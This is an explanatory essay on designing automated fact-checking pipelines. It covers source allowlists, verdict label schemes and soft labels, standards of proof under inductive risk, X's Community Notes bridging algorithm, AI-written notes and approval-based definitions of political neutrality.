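Some of the judge's own abstentions were debatable. In four cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not cover the event itself. Whether a story's origin is enough to refute it depends on the standard of proof, which the pipeline's designer has to set.

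The researchers made the search easy on purpose, so the figure of 56 out of 62 does not mean that judgement causes 90% of errors in ordinary use. When they replaced the small collections with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, or with archived web pages for the AVeriTeC claims, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On AVeriTeC, all the pages the annotators had cited reached the judge for only 6 of 99 claims, and many of those pages were missing from the archive.

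Among the Wikipedia claims, nearly all the extra errors were on those that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The larger collection supplied pages on the right subject, and the judge gave firm verdicts that those pages did not justify. More elaborate search did not recover the lost accuracy, even with up to 11 model calls per claim. A builder should therefore save the passages that the judge receives and check them before attributing errors to the search, because finding ten more reports of the decisive study will not help if the judge already has it.

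### Who chooses the admissible sources

Every pipeline restricts its evidence, if only through its choice of search engine. An allowlist makes the restriction explicit by naming the permitted websites. Niwa and colleagues used one with 1,397 domains for their Japanese test set. The list includes government, university and company sites, members of the national newspaper association, and sites cited repeatedly in Wikipedia's articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections. They argue that an outside institution has vetted each group, which keeps annotators from choosing sources case by case. A blocklist would admit any unreliable site that nobody had listed.

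The objection is that the vetting institutions have viewpoints too. Twelve of the 85 test questions concern nuclear energy. Japan's government has a policy to defend on that subject, and government sites are among the approved sources. Companies' own sites are also on the list. A manufacturer is the best source on its product's features but a poor one on whether the product is safe, and a list of domains treats its pages on both subjects alike. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that they control quality only by domain.

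A designer can reduce this problem by matching sources to claims. A company's page can establish its prices, but a claim about the safety of its products needs independent evidence. The designer should also publish the list of sources and recheck contested claims using a different reasonable list. If the verdict changes, readers need to know that it depends on the choice of sources.

There is a strong case for deferring to official bodies on facts they set or record. New York City's page on its minimum wage is better evidence than any number of newspaper articles. Official bodies also employ specialists and often hold data that nobody else has. But while a question is still under investigation, their statements can go further than the evidence supports or fail to reflect newer evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", and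 it later acknowledged that the virus spreads through the air. A pipeline that treated the post as final would have marked scientists wrong for correctly saying that the virus was airborne. It should have attributed the position to the organization, included the date, and examined the evidence behind it.

Expert consensus is usually a better guide than one agency's position. Few readers can assess a study's methods, and agreement among specialists who have tested each other's work is strong evidence. But a consensus can be wrong. Many doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was a major cause. Fact-checkers also have to choose who counts as an expert. A panel of labour economists and a panel of restaurant owners would probably describe the effects of a wage rise differently, and a profession whose members share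 a political outlook may overlook some objections.

Ignoring consensus leads to false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, even though major scientific assessments had concluded that humans were contributing. A pipeline can make the same mistake if it finds one page on each side and reports that experts disagree. It would then treat the claim that vaccines cause autism, which experts reject, like the claim that a minimum wage reduces employment, which economists still debate.

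To tell these cases apart, a pipeline should check what evidence supports the minority position. A dissenting view deserves space when it has its own evidence that other specialists take seriously, and the published result should indicate how much of the research supports it. The Washington study meets this test, even though, according to EconoFact, it found much larger job losses than earlier research had. The claim that vaccines cause autism fails it, because large studies have looked for a link and found none. The pipeline can reject that claim and cite those studies, so that a reader who doubts the experts can see the evidence that persuaded them.

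## Choosing the verdict labels and the default for unresolved claims

Reporting the Seattle studies fairly took a paragraph, but many pipelines have to reduce such a result to one label from a short list. If the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", a claim that economists still dispute gets the same label as one that a chatbot invented.

### What each set of labels can express

Designers have six main options, and each leaves something out.

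| Form of verdict | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels: supported, unsupported | Whether the pipeline found enough support | Whether an unsupported claim is false, disputed or merely unexamined |
| Three labels, adding "not enough information" | The difference between contrary evidence and missing evidence | Whether good sources disagree |
| Four labels, as in AVeriTeC | That the evidence conflicts or the claim is selective | Which of those two problems the claim has |
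| An ordered scale, such as PolitiFact's | Degrees between true and false | Why a claim landed in the middle |
| A soft label, such as 60% supported, 30% not enough information, 10% refuted | How annotators or a model divide between labels | Why they divide |
| A written sentence | Which part of a claim is wrong, and why | Little, but software cannot easily count or compare sentences |

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) added the fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", in *AVERITEC* because real sources can legitimately disagree. The label also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. In their test set of 1,000 claims, 62.0% are refuted, 25.5% are supported, 6.3% carry the fourth label and 6.2% lack enough evidence.

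A pipeline should have one label for conflicting evidence and another for missing context, because readers need different things in each case. If two good studies disagree about job losses, readers should hold off on drawing a conclusion. But suppose a minister boasts that wages rose by 10% and doesn't mention that prices rose by 15% over the same period. Nobody disputes either figure, and readers only need to see the second one.

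*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines conflict more narrowly, applying the label only when credible, directly relevant evidence points both ways and nothing resolves the conflict. However, its training data includes claims from AVeriTeC, some of which are labelled "conflicting" because of cherry-picking. Anyone who combines datasets has to check that a shared label means the same thing in each.

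### Three meanings of "half true"

PolitiFact defines "half true" as partially accurate but missing important details or taking things out of context. That definition already covers two faults, and the phrase suggests a third:

- **Mixture.** "The council raised the minimum wage and cut business taxes", when it only raised the wage.
- **Missing context.** "Burglaries rose by 50%", in a village where they went from two to three.
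- **Uncertainty.** "The wage rise cost jobs", when one good study finds losses and another finds none.

The jobs claim does not fit PolitiFact's definition. But if a scale has no label for unsettled evidence, a judge model may put an uncertain claim in the middle, and readers may take "half true" to mean that the claim has a 50% chance of being true. One remedy is a separate option outside the scale. The prompt in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) adds "no verdict" to PolitiFact's grades, for statements without enough context or information.

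Splitting a statement into atomic claims works when some parts are true and others false, but it doesn't help with the burglary claim, which is a single true claim. The system should flag missing context separately and state the missing fact.

The wording of a grade matters too. PolitiFact renamed its "barely true" grade "mostly false" in 2011 to reduce misreading, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). The grade's meaning stayed the same.

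Professional fact-checkers agree on the direction of a verdict more than on the exact grade. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier comparison in which PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, gave different verdicts on 228 of 749 matching claims. Only one real conflict remained once the researchers allowed for the sites' different rating scales. A model whose verdict is one step away from PolitiFact's may be no further from it than Snopes's verdict would be.

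### How well models use a five-point scale

*FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) tested models on 150 statements that PolitiFact, Snopes, *The Washington Post* and CNN had checked between January 2024 and January 2025. It mapped the outlets' verdicts onto five grades: false, mostly false, half true, mostly true and true. The set has 42 false statements and 27 in each of the other grades.

Their pipeline splits a statement into atomic claims, writes questions about each one and searches the web for answers. A model then grades each claim, followed by the whole statement. The available labels include "unverifiable".

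When verdicts form an ordered scale, scoring should penalize small errors less than large ones. Chowdhury and colleagues numbered the grades from 1 to 5 and squared the difference between the model's grade and the fact-checker's. Calling a false statement "mostly false" gives an error of 1, while calling it "mostly true" gives an error of 9. They left "unverifiable" answers out of the average because that label has no position on the scale.

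| Model | Average error, statement alone | Average error, full pipeline | Statements graded, alone | Statements graded, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.3 | 1.3 | 89 | 101 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | 1.6 | 72 | 135 |

The pipeline clearly helped, but squared error favors cautious answers. A program that always answered "half true" would have an average squared error of 2.2 on the 150 statements, while being exactly right on only 27. That error is slightly lower than Gemini's without the pipeline, though Gemini graded only some of the statements.

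Chowdhury and colleagues also gave each model three attempts and kept the one closest to the fact-checker's verdict, which cut the pipeline's errors to 0.8 for Gemini and 1.0 for Mistral. Nobody could do this with a new claim, because picking the closest attempt requires already knowing the correct verdict. Even then, Mistral labelled only 22% of the half-true statements correctly. It labelled 40% "mostly true" and 33% "mostly false".

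Gemini's most common error was also to grade half-true statements "mostly true". Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the model counted the accurate facts and missed a bad inference drawn from them. Both models are small and date from 2024, so current ones probably do better. But the grade itself may be part of the problem, as the researchers also suggest, and a stronger model would not fix that.

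In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of verdict grades affects accuracy. They ran Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims, first with five grades, then with those merged into three and two. The best model, with search, matched PolitiFact's verdict on 40.5% of claims with five grades, 58.9% with three and 73.4% with two. Much of that difference comes from chance, because fewer grades are easier to guess. Guessing in proportion to how common each grade is would score 21%, 37% and 50%, so the model's lead over guessing grew only from 19 points with five grades to 23 with two.

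### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

Human annotators also disagree about verdicts, and a single gold label hides this. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) counted these disagreements while building the dataset now called AmbiFC. Workers turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into claims. Two annotators then judged whether each section of a relevant Wikipedia page supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, and three more judged any section that seemed to contain evidence.

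| Annotators' verdicts | Sections |
|---|---|
| Full agreement | 63,201 |
| Supported against neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted against neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported against refuted | 6,248 |

Annotators disagreed about whether a section settled the claim (one chose "neutral" and another did not) five times as often as they disagreed about whether it supported or refuted the claim. The count for full agreement overstates how much annotators agreed, because sections without evidence usually had only two annotators. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36.

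One of the claims is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the sweet kind has added basil. Careful readers could disagree about whether this refutes the claim or is too small a difference to matter.

A soft label preserves such a split. Suppose that ten annotators judge the jobs claim: six choose "supported", three "not enough information" and one "refuted". The soft label is then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A common way to score a verdict is to subtract these shares from the weights the verdict gives each label, square the differences and add them up. A hard verdict of "supported" puts all its weight on one label, so its error is

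$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.3)^2 + (0-0.1)^2 = 0.26.$$

The table compares this with other verdicts. The last column replaces the annotators' shares with a hard gold label, the majority's "supported".

| Verdict | Weights | Error against the 60/30/10 split | Error against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard "supported" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Soft, matching the annotators | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 |
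| Soft, slightly off | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Equal weights | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Hard "refuted" | 0, 0, 1 | 1.26 | 2 |

The choice of gold label reverses the ranking of the top two rows. A benchmark with hard labels penalises a model for reporting a disagreement among the benchmark's annotators. Soft scoring also has a weakness, because it ranks equal weights above the hard "supported" verdict even though a program could assign equal weights without reading the claim. A benchmark that uses soft labels should therefore also report how often a model's top label matches the annotators' majority label.

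When 60% of annotators label a claim as supported, that also doesn't mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true. They may all have read the same misleading page, or the claim may be ambiguous. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) studied the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that ambiguous wording explained much of the variation in labels. AmbiFC has similar cases, and 15% of its claims had some sections that supported them and others that refuted them. For example, a claim that the drinking age is 18 is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. Here the verdict can name the country instead of giving a percentage.

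Soft labels can be useful in training even if the finished system gives only one label. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built them from annotators' confidence, second choices and disagreements. Classifiers trained on these soft labels performed better on tests with hard labels, and the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

### One word or a sentence

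The designer also has to decide how long published verdicts should be. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they reach and explain their verdicts. Two of them, both from Poland, saw clear advantages in labels such as "true" and "half-true", because readers understand them at once. One, who directs a fact-checking organisation, added that labels "make reality much simpler than it is". He would rather readers remembered a sentence, for example that a claim goes against the most recent reports. Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica already publish their verdicts as sentences.

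The same director saw a danger in writing verdicts as sentences, because writers have more room to slant them through their choice of verbs. A pipeline can limit this by building its sentences from a fixed pattern that gives, for example, what the evidence shows, what is missing and the date.

The interviewees found half-true claims harder to check and explain than false ones. Some had abandoned unproven claims for lack of information, while another thought them worth publishing because "the lack of information is also information". Abandoned claims are also missing from the many research test sets that are built from published fact-checks.

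Confidence scores did not impress the fact-checkers much. The director asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another fact-checker said a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, such as that the key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. These are the preferences of ten professionals, and the interviews did not test which format leaves readers better informed. Still, there is no drawback to printing the reason next to the number.

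### How test sets lose the difficult claims

Researchers often reduce detailed verdicts to "true" and "false" to calculate a simple accuracy score. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) does this for FactCheckQA, a set of 20,871 claims with verdicts from fact-checking organisations. It searches each verdict's text for key words and, for example, labels a claim false if the verdict contains "false" or "scam" anywhere. Taken literally, that rule would also turn "partly false" into "false".

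The rules classified 12,515 claims as false and 1,710 as true. The other 6,646, or 32%, fitted neither label. They include mixtures of true and false statements, satire, claims that used to be true, and claims that are misleading but not false. Bashlovkina and colleagues released these as a separate subset but measured accuracy only on the rest, where the largest model they tested scored 80%. They built FactCheckQA to test models on controversial questions, but the score excludes many of the claims whose answers fact-checkers found complicated.

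Other researchers keep partly true claims and count them as either true or false. For their two-grade test, Sahitaj and colleagues counted 3,534 half-true claims as "mostly true", so more than a third of the claims in that group were only half true. *TRUST Agents* (2026) also counts "half true" as true. Saju and colleagues, in the study of opinions and facts, counted "partly false or misleading" as false. The same verdict on the same misleading claim could therefore be right on one test and wrong on another.

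Dataset builders discard some claims before assigning a final label. For AVeriTeC, one annotator gathered evidence and chose a verdict, and a second chose a verdict from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. This removes claims with poor evidence, as intended, but it can also remove claims on which careful people reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Thorne and colleagues used software to merge their annotators' verdicts and dropped the 5% of annotations with the most uncertainty.

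A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system handles contested claims well. Builders can avoid the problem by storing the fact-checker's original wording with each claim and reporting accuracy separately for claims that fit no simple label.

### What two defaults do to a claim and its negation

A pipeline with only two labels needs a default label for claims that the evidence does not settle. Benchmarks have used opposite defaults. NewsBench labels unresolved claims as true, while ProClaim-eval, which tests scientific claims, labels claims without substantive support as refuted.

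To see what each rule does, suppose the restaurants did close, nobody has seen their accounts yet, and the owners and a trade union make opposite claims about the cause.

| Claim | Unresolved means true | Unresolved means refuted | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wage rise caused the closures | True | Refuted | Not enough information |
| The wage rise did not cause the closures | True | Refuted | Not enough information |

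Exactly one of the two claims is true, so applying either default to both will get one wrong. A pipeline that checks only the owners' press release would not reveal the contradiction. It would accept the owners' claim under one default and reject it under the other, on the same evidence.

Each rule has an advantage. If unresolved claims count as refuted, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes the claim, which discourages chatbots from inventing details. If they count as true, the checker must find contrary evidence before telling someone they are wrong. But a failure to supply evidence does not make a claim false, and Wang and colleagues include this point in OpenFC's definition of "not enough information".

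A default also encourages evasive wording. Under the stricter rule, the union could avoid a "refuted" verdict by saying there is no evidence that the wage rise caused the closures. That statement is about the evidence and may well be correct, but readers will probably hear it as a denial that the wage rise caused them.

Missing evidence counts against a claim when a complete record would contain that evidence if the claim were true. If the full council minutes list every vote and show none on the minimum wage, they refute the claim that the council voted on it. The claim is not refuted just because ten search results don't mention a vote. A pipeline can safely treat an omission as refutation only if the designer has identified the source as complete for the matter in question.

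### How the cost of error sets the standard of proof

A "not enough information" label avoids the contradiction, but the designer still has to decide how much information is enough. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that evidence alone cannot settle this. No evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

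The threshold for publishing an early verdict rests on the same reasoning. A pipeline that chooses between three labels needs two thresholds. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $C_S$ the cost of a wrong "supported", $C_R$ the cost of a wrong "refuted", and $A$ the cost of giving no verdict. Provided that $A$ is small enough for the two ranges not to overlap, the pipeline should answer

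$$\text{"supported" if } p > 1 - \frac{A}{C_S}, \qquad \text{"refuted" if } p < \frac{A}{C_R},$$

and "not enough information" in between.

For example, a pipeline might check the claim that a town's tap water is safe to drink after a flood. A wrong "supported" verdict makes people ill, so it gets a penalty of 20. A wrong "refuted" verdict makes them buy bottled water they didn't need, so it gets a penalty of 2, and giving no verdict gets a penalty of 1. To minimize the expected penalty, the pipeline should label the claim "supported" only if the probability that the water is safe is above 95%, but it can label it "refuted" if that probability is below 50%.

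If somebody claims that the water is unsafe, the harms of wrongly supporting and wrongly refuting the claim are reversed. If the water has a 30% chance of being safe, the pipeline refutes "the water is safe" and supports "the water is unsafe", so its verdicts agree. The fixed defaults could not ensure this agreement, because they depend on a claim's wording rather than on what happens if people believe it.

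The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave other people to weigh the consequences. Publishing a soft label is consistent with his advice and suits readers who face different risks. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting the claim that the probability is correct.

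Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's side in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by showing that such judgements begin long before the conclusion. In one of her cases, a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which tumours were malignant. Someone had to classify the borderline slides, and a mistake in either direction would have affected the estimate of dioxin's danger. A judge model makes a similar choice when it labels a borderline passage "supporting" or "neutral", as AmbiFC's annotators did thousands of times, and the final percentage depends on those choices.

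This need not let a designer's politics decide the verdicts. Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help to set how much evidence a conclusion needs but may not replace evidence. Wanting the wage rise to succeed is no reason to believe that it didn't eliminate any jobs. People will still disagree about how much harm a wrong verdict does. A union and a restaurant association, for example, would judge the harm of a wrong verdict about wages differently. The designer should therefore set thresholds by type of claim, publish them before checking begins, and apply the same one to an accusation of bribery whichever party the accused belongs to.

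## Verdicts that report how different groups see a claim

If a trade union and a restaurant association disagree about which error does more harm, they will also object to different verdicts. A pipeline can report the disagreement instead of choosing a side. Three proposals for doing this would treat the claim "the minimum wage is too low" differently.

- **Listing perspectives** gives the main arguments for and against a rise, each with its evidence.
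- **A conditional verdict** names a standard and judges the claim by it, for example "true if a full-time worker should be able to rent a one-bedroom flat".
- **Selecting by cross-group approval** takes several draft answers and publishes the one that supporters and opponents of a rise both accept.

Only the conditional verdict assesses whether anything is true. A list of views leaves that judgement to the reader, and an approval rating measures how people react to a text.

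### Listing perspectives with their evidence

In *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*, Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) asked systems to list perspectives on a claim, with evidence for each. They argued that checking facts does not correct a one-sided selection of opinions, since a search engine can return ten accurate pages that all make the same case. Their dataset, Perspectrum, pairs 907 claims from debating websites, such as "animals should have lawful rights", with 11,164 perspectives (one-sentence arguments for or against a claim) and 8,092 paragraphs of evidence.

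A system has to find the sentences that address the claim, sort them into support and opposition, and match each with a paragraph that backs it up. It also has to merge sentences that make the same point. Crowd workers wrote 4,507 of the sentences as paraphrases of others, so a system that didn't merge them would make one argument look like several.

Chen and colleagues assumed that every claim deserved a debate, and they did not assess whether the sources were credible. A fact-checker needs to check both. Their annotators checked whether a paragraph supported a perspective, but a false paragraph can do that too. Given the claim that vaccines cause autism, such a system would present arguments for and against it side by side, creating false balance.

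A pipeline should list perspectives only for claims that evidence cannot settle, and it should check the factual claims within each perspective. For example, one perspective against animal rights is that "animals have no interest or rationality". This is partly a claim about how animals think, and research on animal behaviour provides relevant evidence.

### Verdicts that depend on a stated standard

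A conditional verdict works best when people agree on the figures but disagree about a definition. Suppose a minister says poverty has fallen over the past ten years. The table follows two households in an invented country, with all amounts adjusted for inflation.

| | Ten years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Income of household A | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| Income of household B | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Fixed poverty line | $16,000 | $16,000 |
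| Relative poverty line, 60% of the median income | $18,000 | $24,000 |

By the fixed line, household A has escaped poverty and B was never poor. By the relative line, A is still poor and B has become poor, because the median income grew faster than theirs. If the rest of the country followed the same pattern, a pipeline could publish this:

> The claim is true if poverty means living on less than $16,000 a year at today's prices, but false if it means living on less than 60% of the median income.

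Each half is an ordinary claim that a checker can test against income records. As with the standard for "failed" in the tax-cut example, the checker should use the speaker's own definition if there is one. Otherwise, the designer should keep to definitions that statistical agencies already publish, because somebody who searches long enough can find a definition that makes almost any claim true.

Conditional verdicts help little when the dispute is about evidence. A reader who saw "True if the Washington study is right" still wouldn't know whether Seattle's minimum wage led to job losses.

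### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes is the largest working system that selects text based on approval from different groups. Contributors write short notes on posts, and others rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Until February 2022, a note needed a large enough share of helpful ratings. X then switched to a bridging algorithm, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful.

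The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a method that streaming services also use to predict which films a viewer will like. It arranges the ratings in a grid of raters and notes, most of it empty, and finds a few numbers for each rater and note that together reproduce the ratings. The predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$ is

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

- $\mu$ is the baseline, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
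- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have accounted for what they can.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm places raters on a line, close together if they rate the same notes alike. This line roughly matches the left-right political spectrum, although nobody enters the raters' politics. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the core rule publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, provided the note passes some further checks, such as a minimum number of ratings.

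The product $f_u f_n$ is what makes support from one side insufficient. Suppose that 50 people rate two notes. Forty belong to one camp, with $f_u = 1$, and ten to the other, with $f_u = -1$. All have average leniency, so $i_u = 0$. The baseline is 0.17, the value that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) gives for X's full data. Everyone in the larger camp finds note A helpful and nobody in the smaller camp does, so an exact fit requires

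$$0.17 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.17 + i_n - f_n = 0.$$

Adding the two equations gives $i_n = 0.33$, and subtracting them gives $f_n = 0.50$. Note B gets the same number of helpful ratings, but from 80% of each camp.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings, larger camp | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Helpful ratings, smaller camp | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 80% |
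| Helpfulness $i_n$, exact fit | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Position $f_n$, exact fit | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpfulness $i_n$, with X's penalties | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Position $f_n$, with X's penalties | 0.52 | 0.08 |

A majority vote would treat the two notes the same way. The bridging rule attributes much of note A's support to the raters' viewpoint, so it rejects note A on both conditions and accepts note B.

The penalties in the last two rows stop the algorithm from reading too much into a few ratings. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a charge for every number that differs from zero, and the charge on $i_n$ is five times the charge on $f_n$. Laprevotte calculates that the charge on $i_n$ acts like about nine extra ratings that pull a note's helpfulness towards zero. If $k$ people rate a note and $\bar r$ is the average part of their ratings that the other terms leave unexplained, then

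$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

A note rated by equal numbers from each camp, and found helpful by 80% of both, would score 0.33 after 10 ratings and 0.43 after 20. It would rise above the 0.40 threshold without anyone changing their opinion of it. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every core condition except that threshold. A third had high enough average ratings and only needed more ratings.

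X publishes roughly one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the post. The core model does not decide every case, because X also uses other scoring models, including one added in late 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, only 59% of published notes met both of the model's main conditions.

All of these models place viewpoints on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the core model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also divided raters little along the second line, but 11.7% of those that divided them most along it.

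Some of those unpublished notes may be less helpful. But when a trusting conservative and a distrustful one both find a note helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement, and a model with only a left–right scale would not detect that.

### Doubted posts that are true

Community Notes can correct a false post but cannot confirm a true one. To measure how much this matters, Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. They excluded posts that were replies or had since disappeared, then looked up the Community Notes on the remaining 29,294.

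Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of these true. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that a post was not misleading, but X displayed none of them because its published code allows "helpful" status only for notes that call a post misleading. According to its documentation, X plans to change this rule. Raters judged confirming notes helpful in 60.6% of their ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that criticised the same posts, so low ratings don't explain why the confirming notes were not displayed.

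The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, and Grok makes mistakes. Wack and Warren gave a sample to Perplexity's search model. Among the cases it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. By Perplexity's judgements, the share of true posts would be 50.2%. This check is weaker than a human one would be, because two models that search the same web can share errors. The requests also come from people who choose to ask Grok, and they differ politically from those who ask its rivals. Even with a large error rate, though, many of the posts that users doubted would be true.

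A system that can only label posts "misleading" loses some epistemic neutrality because it cannot confirm accurate ones. If someone posts an accurate but surprising unemployment figure and hundreds of readers call it fake, the best the system can do is leave the post unlabelled. Readers cannot distinguish it from a false post that nobody has checked. Professional fact-checkers also seldom confirm claims. In the collection of 39 organisations' work that Wack and Warren examined, 8% of verdicts were "true". A pipeline that answers readers' questions should publish its positive verdicts as readily as its negative ones.

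### Notes written by language models

Since 2025, X has allowed outside developers to submit notes written by language models, and human contributors rate these notes like any others. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, prompted to find sources from across the political spectrum, searched the web and X. A second model decided whether a post warranted a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and on 6.9% for lack of evidence.

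The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the researchers compared the two sets using 108,169 ratings. Among raters in the political centre, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human-written ones on the scale from 0 to 1. When Li and Bakker sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was also about 0.10 among left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

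Fewer of the model's notes were published, 13.1% compared with 18.0% of the human ones. X showed posts to automated writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the model usually started later and its notes collected fewer ratings. The penalty on $i_n$ lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

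Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to credit the model's notes than people's notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative. Among the less favourable ratings, 36.6% of those for the model's notes said that no note was needed, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion as a factual claim, compared with 25.7% for people's notes. About the same share of these ratings called the note incorrect, 24.0% for the model and 22.6% for people. The model seems to have gained approval through sourcing and tone. The study did not independently check the accuracy of the model's notes.

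### Maximum equal approval

Chatbots can apply a similar idea to whole answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a politically neutral answer as one that reaches "maximum equal approval". Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the average approval that answer $y$ receives from two opposing sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal P$, if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

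$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal P} \; |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

The frontier matters because an answer that both sides dislike equally also leaves no gap between them. A refusal might do this.

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 disputed American issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, a discussion site, ranging from neutral to heated. They collected default answers to each question from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write three more answers, one from each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. The scale runs from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval.

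| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default and the balanced answer have the same average gap, 0.01, but both sides preferred the balanced answer. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, while no other kind of answer did so on more than three. The other four defaults pleased liberals more on average, though most models' defaults pleased conservatives more on a few issues, such as school vouchers.

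People lost little by reading a balanced answer instead of one written for their side, less than 0.10 on average. The loss was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where it was 0.26 for conservatives. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were "not two sides of this coin".

Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is a modest level of approval, since "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75. All the participants were Americans recruited through one online panel.

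The definition sets the sides separately for each issue, which is an advantage over a single political scale. For example, participants' views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall.

### Whether approval can stand in for truth

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore do not show that maximum equal approval would work for factual verdicts. A serious objection to using it there is that people can reject an accurate answer because they dislike it.

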